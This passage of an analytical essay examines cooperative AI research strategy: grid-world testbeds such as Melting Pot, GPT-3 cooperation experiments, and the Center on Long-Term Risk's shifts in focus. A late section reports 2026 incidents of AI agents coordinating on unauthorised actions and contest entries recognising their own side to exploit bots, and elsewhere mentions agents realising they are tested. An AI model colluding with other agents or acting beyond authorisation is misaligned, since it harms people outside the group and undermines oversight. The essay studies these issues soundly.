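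Writing the stories was harder than the researchers expected. They paid people to write some and had a version of GPT-3 write others, then checked whether each story had the incentives of the intended game. They rejected 34 of the 80 prisoner's dilemmas that people wrote, often because the story was a game of Chicken or a Stag Hunt. Paid checkers rejected 264 of the 400 that the model wrote. When the researchers reviewed a sample of 20 prisoner's dilemmas, they disagreed with the checkers on 17 of them. The final set has 786 stories across all the games.

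If a story meant to be a prisoner's dilemma isn't one, a "cooperative" answer to it means very little. Grid worlds have an advantage here because their designers set the rewards themselves and can check the incentives.

Chan and colleagues found that, among models OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, larger ones cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma, shared more equally and chose more proportionate punishments. Size made little difference in the GPT-3 models without this fine-tuning. The version of GPT-3 that OpenAI described in 2020 was not fine-tuned this way, so a researcher who started that year would probably have found no clear trend.

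Even the fine-tuned models did not behave like strategic players. They responded in much the same way whether the story described a single encounter or an endless series, a difference central to the theory of cooperation. The largest one cooperated much less when the researchers told it to act as a game theorist. In conversations, one of the newest models began with cooperative advice in 29 of 36 cases, and it often kept to that advice even when the researchers said the other party was an enemy.

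So early language models were a poor place to study strategic cooperation in 2020 and 2021, but trying them was cheap. At the rates Chan and colleagues report, paying workers for the final round of stories and checks cost less than $4,000, not counting earlier attempts or the researchers' own time. A group that did this work would have learned early how to test these models and how easily such tests go wrong.

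### How the Center on Long-Term Risk changed course

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which had about 14 full-time staff at the end of 2021, is a useful comparison because it had its own reasons for studying cooperation and had to choose among the same options. It was not an independent judge, though, because it advised the funder on the commitment that created the Cooperative AI Foundation, three of its staff helped set the foundation up, and Allan Dafoe co-wrote one of its 2021 papers.

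The Center on Long-Term Risk also began with reinforcement learning. In its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, the group said it wanted to build a field around bargaining between artificial learners, using game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). By March 2021 it had started a collection of algorithms and environments for other researchers to use. It wrote of one of its papers from this period that the algorithm probably had little practical use and that the value lay partly in helping its own researchers learn MARL.

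In the same update, the group criticised the sequential social dilemmas that others were using. Those games had one obvious cooperative outcome, while real disputes usually have several, and the parties disagree about which is best. The standard example is Bach or Stravinsky, in which two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. With invented payoffs, going together is worth 2 to the friend who gets the preferred concert and 1 to the other, and going separately is worth nothing. Two agents that train together can settle on either concert and earn an average of 1.5 each. But if half of all training runs settle on Bach and half on Stravinsky, agents from different runs end up at different concerts half the time, and the average falls to 0.75.

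The group found this kind of failure in experiments with LOLA, the opponent-shaping method. Agents trained separately often did worse than they could have in a repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky, but not in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This matters because competing companies will train their agents separately.

The group published this criticism four months before Melting Pot came out, so a better choice of games was available within MARL. Melting Pot partly addressed the criticism, because its agents always face strangers and the players in Allelopathic Harvest disagree about which berries are best. Still, in many of its best-known games, cooperating means something fairly obvious, such as cleaning the river.

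The group's plans for 2022 were the first to include "exploring possibilities for Cooperative AI research using large language models". This was one item in a long list, but the group wrote it months before ChatGPT appeared. Chan and colleagues published their results in March 2023, the same year as the Melting Pot contest.

Mia Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* (June 2024) proposed measuring the properties of language models that could make conflict worse, such as spite, vengefulness and a readiness to make large threats. She was fairly uncertain whether results from current models would carry over to more advanced ones, and thought the group would probably make another major change of direction within a few years. She therefore expected the skills researchers gained to be more useful than the measurements, and advised against spending much time on details such as finding the best prompt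 for a current model.

The group had changed what it experimented on, but it still had the same doubt about whether the results would transfer. Her answer was to choose work that would be useful even if the group changed again. The same test could have guided the plans for Melting Pot in 2021, and it would have favoured the evaluation design over the hundreds of trained bots.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* puts most of the research effort into experiments with language models. The group's *Research* now lists two main agendas. One covers the personas of language models and how training can spread unwanted traits. The other, which grew out of surrogate goals, covers safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off. The group considers its 2020 programme still influential, especially on the second agenda. Theory lasted longer there than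 the work with reinforcement learners, but this is only one group, and it had always put much of its effort into theory.

### Was the field too crowded?

Some people objected that multi-agent reinforcement learning did not need more researchers. By one count, Google Scholar indexed nearly 10,000 papers on it in 2020, so a few more would hardly change the field.

Supporters could reply that MARL researchers had concentrated on games of pure competition or pure cooperation, as the Center on Long-Term Risk pointed out in 2021. But the group also acknowledged a fair amount of recent work on social dilemmas, so this reply only partly answers the objection.

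A crowded field is a weaker reason against building a test suite than against developing another algorithm, because a shared test becomes more useful when there are more algorithms to compare. If DeepMind was right in 2021 that nobody had a systematic way to test agents with unfamiliar partners, Melting Pot filled a gap. Researchers later used its games more than its test, but this was hard to foresee.

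The objection is more persuasive if the alternative is language models. Almost no research existed in 2021 on how they cooperate, and even in March 2023 Chan and colleagues named only one closely similar paper, from 2022. Researchers could have contributed something new more easily there, if the models had been good enough to study.

### Could anyone see language models coming?

In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that language models' errors in predicting text fall smoothly and predictably as the models, their training data and the computing power grow. GPT-3 followed in May and fitted the pattern. Critics of the grid worlds can therefore argue that a careful researcher should have expected language models to become the systems that mattered.

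Those results gave reason to expect better text prediction, but they did not show that a model would follow instructions, use tools or pursue a goal over many steps. Chan and colleagues' results support this distinction, since size alone did not make the models more cooperative. In December 2020, it was reasonable to think that agents trained by reinforcement learning were at least as likely as language models to become important.

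Doing nothing about language models is harder to defend. In 2021, partly on the advice of the Center on Long-Term Risk, the funder behind the Cooperative AI Foundation also invested in Anthropic, a new company led by Dario Amodei, the GPT-3 author who had helped organise the 2020 workshop. An investment isn't a research plan, but the funder and its advisers clearly knew that language models might matter. A small project on them would have cost a few thousand dollars in 2021 and would have been an obvious hedge by 2022. The foundation's only early grant for such work is dated from 2023.

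### The case against more toy dilemmas

An old objection to grid worlds is that their results do not generalise. Clifton anticipated it in 2020. He expected the most powerful future systems to have quite different architectures from existing ones. He still supported experiments because some features of deep learning might persist, and because the experiments could lay the groundwork for studying more advanced systems even if those features didn't.

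In November 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argued that running the prisoner's dilemma again is unlikely to help. It gives four reasons, mainly about experiments with language models. The last column below is an inference from how grid-world agents learn.

| Problem | Language models in simple dilemmas | Reinforcement learners in grid worlds |
|---|---|---|
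| The scenarios are too simple to generalise from | Yes | Yes |
| Wording, or having read about the game, affects behaviour | Yes | No, because the agents read nothing |
| The agents do not pursue goals consistently | Often | Less so, because training rewards them for points |
| The agents may realise that they are in a test | Yes | No |

By this count, grid worlds have fewer problems than the experiments that replaced them. Only the first problem applies fully to grid worlds, but it is serious and not easy to fix because, as the Cooperative AI Foundation points out, a more complex scenario makes it harder to tell whether an agent is cooperative or just good at reasoning.

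The third problem could mislead people about safety. An agent that isn't really pursuing its own interests may look cooperative because it hasn't noticed that it could gain by defecting, but a more capable successor might notice.

The foundation suggests studying the properties of agents instead. It lists five groups: basic motives such as altruism or spite, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitment, behaviour around norms, and strategic ability. Researchers would study how a property affects the outcome when agents interact, and measure how much of it a given agent has. An example of the first is the GovSim test in which agents were prompted to consider what would happen if everybody took too much. An example of the second is a set of questions that tests how models reason about decisions.

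Grid worlds suit the first kind of work because researchers can set some properties directly, such as an agent's patience in Gathering or how much it values other agents' rewards in SocialJax. Giving a language model an exact amount of patience or altruism is much harder.

The agent-properties approach was barely possible in 2020. An agent trained to play Clean Up can play only Clean Up, so nobody can measure whether it keeps promises in different situations. The approach makes sense as advice for 2025, but it does not show that researchers made a mistake five years earlier. The foundation acknowledges that researchers using this approach may leave out or misdefine an important property, and that an agent may behave differently in one group than in another. It would keep simulated dilemmas to check whether agents with certain properties interact as researchers predicted.

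Another limit became clear in 2026, when AI agents in several incidents coordinated on actions that nobody had authorised. Most grid-world research treats the failure to cooperate as the problem, so it was poor preparation for agents that cooperate well with each other at the expense of people outside the group. Hewson notes in *Foundations of Cooperative AI Through an LLM Lens* that the abilities that reduce conflict between agents can also help them organise for harmful ends. The Melting Pot contest came closest to the problem by accident, when some entries recognised their own side and exploited the bots. The organisers treated this as a flaw in the scoring. It could also have started research on collusion, but there is little sign that it helped anyone prepare for the 2026 incidents.

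### Building now or waiting

In its 2021 update, the Center on Long-Term Risk considered the argument for waiting, which is that people will one day have capable and trustworthy AI assistants that can solve cooperation problems better than anyone can today. The group replied that such assistants may never exist, because efforts to make AI systems trustworthy could fail early or companies could race past that stage. Early systems might also lock in bad ways of bargaining, or face conflicts so quickly that there would be no time to think.

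These are good reasons to start studying cooperation early, but much weaker reasons to build a particular testbed. A researcher could accept all of them and still spend two years on theory until it became clearer which kind of agent would matter.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. All the numbers are invented. Let the work be worth 100 if the agents it uses are still the ones that matter when it is finished. Let p be the chance of that, and s the share of the value that would transfer if they are not. Building now is then worth

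100 × [p + (1 − p) × s]

Waiting lets researchers choose the right kind of agent, but they start late and with less experience. Suppose this leaves them with 60.

| Chance the agents stay relevant (p) | s = 10% | s = 30% | s = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28 | 44 | 60 |
| 40% | 46 | 58 | 70 |
| 60% | 64 | 72 | 80 |

With p at 40 per cent, building now beats waiting if more than a third of the work would transfer. Someone in 2020 could reasonably have defended any row of the table. Clifton expected architectures to change, which suggests one of the upper rows, where the case for building depends mostly on transfer. With hindsight, p is close to zero for grid-world agents, so more than 60 per cent of the work's value would have had to transfer for building to beat waiting.

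Researchers could also have put a quarter of their effort into grid worlds straight away and saved the rest. This can be better than either extreme if the early work produces most of what transfers. With p at 40 per cent and s at 30 per cent, a full effort would transfer 30 points if the agents became outdated. Suppose a quarter of the effort would transfer 18 of those 30 points, and would be worth 25 if the agents stayed relevant. The early work is then worth 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 18, or about 21, and the saved effort is worth three quarters of 60, or 45. The total is 66, compared with 58 for building everything immediately and 60 for waiting.

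The assumption that transfer comes early is plausible for Melting Pot, because the 2021 paper already contained the test design that the Concordia contest later used. By this reasoning, the first version of the suite was a sensible investment, and a contest to try it out probably was too. The expanded 2022 edition is harder to justify because it mostly added games and bots for one kind of agent, when instruction-following language models already gave researchers reason to hold back some of their effort.
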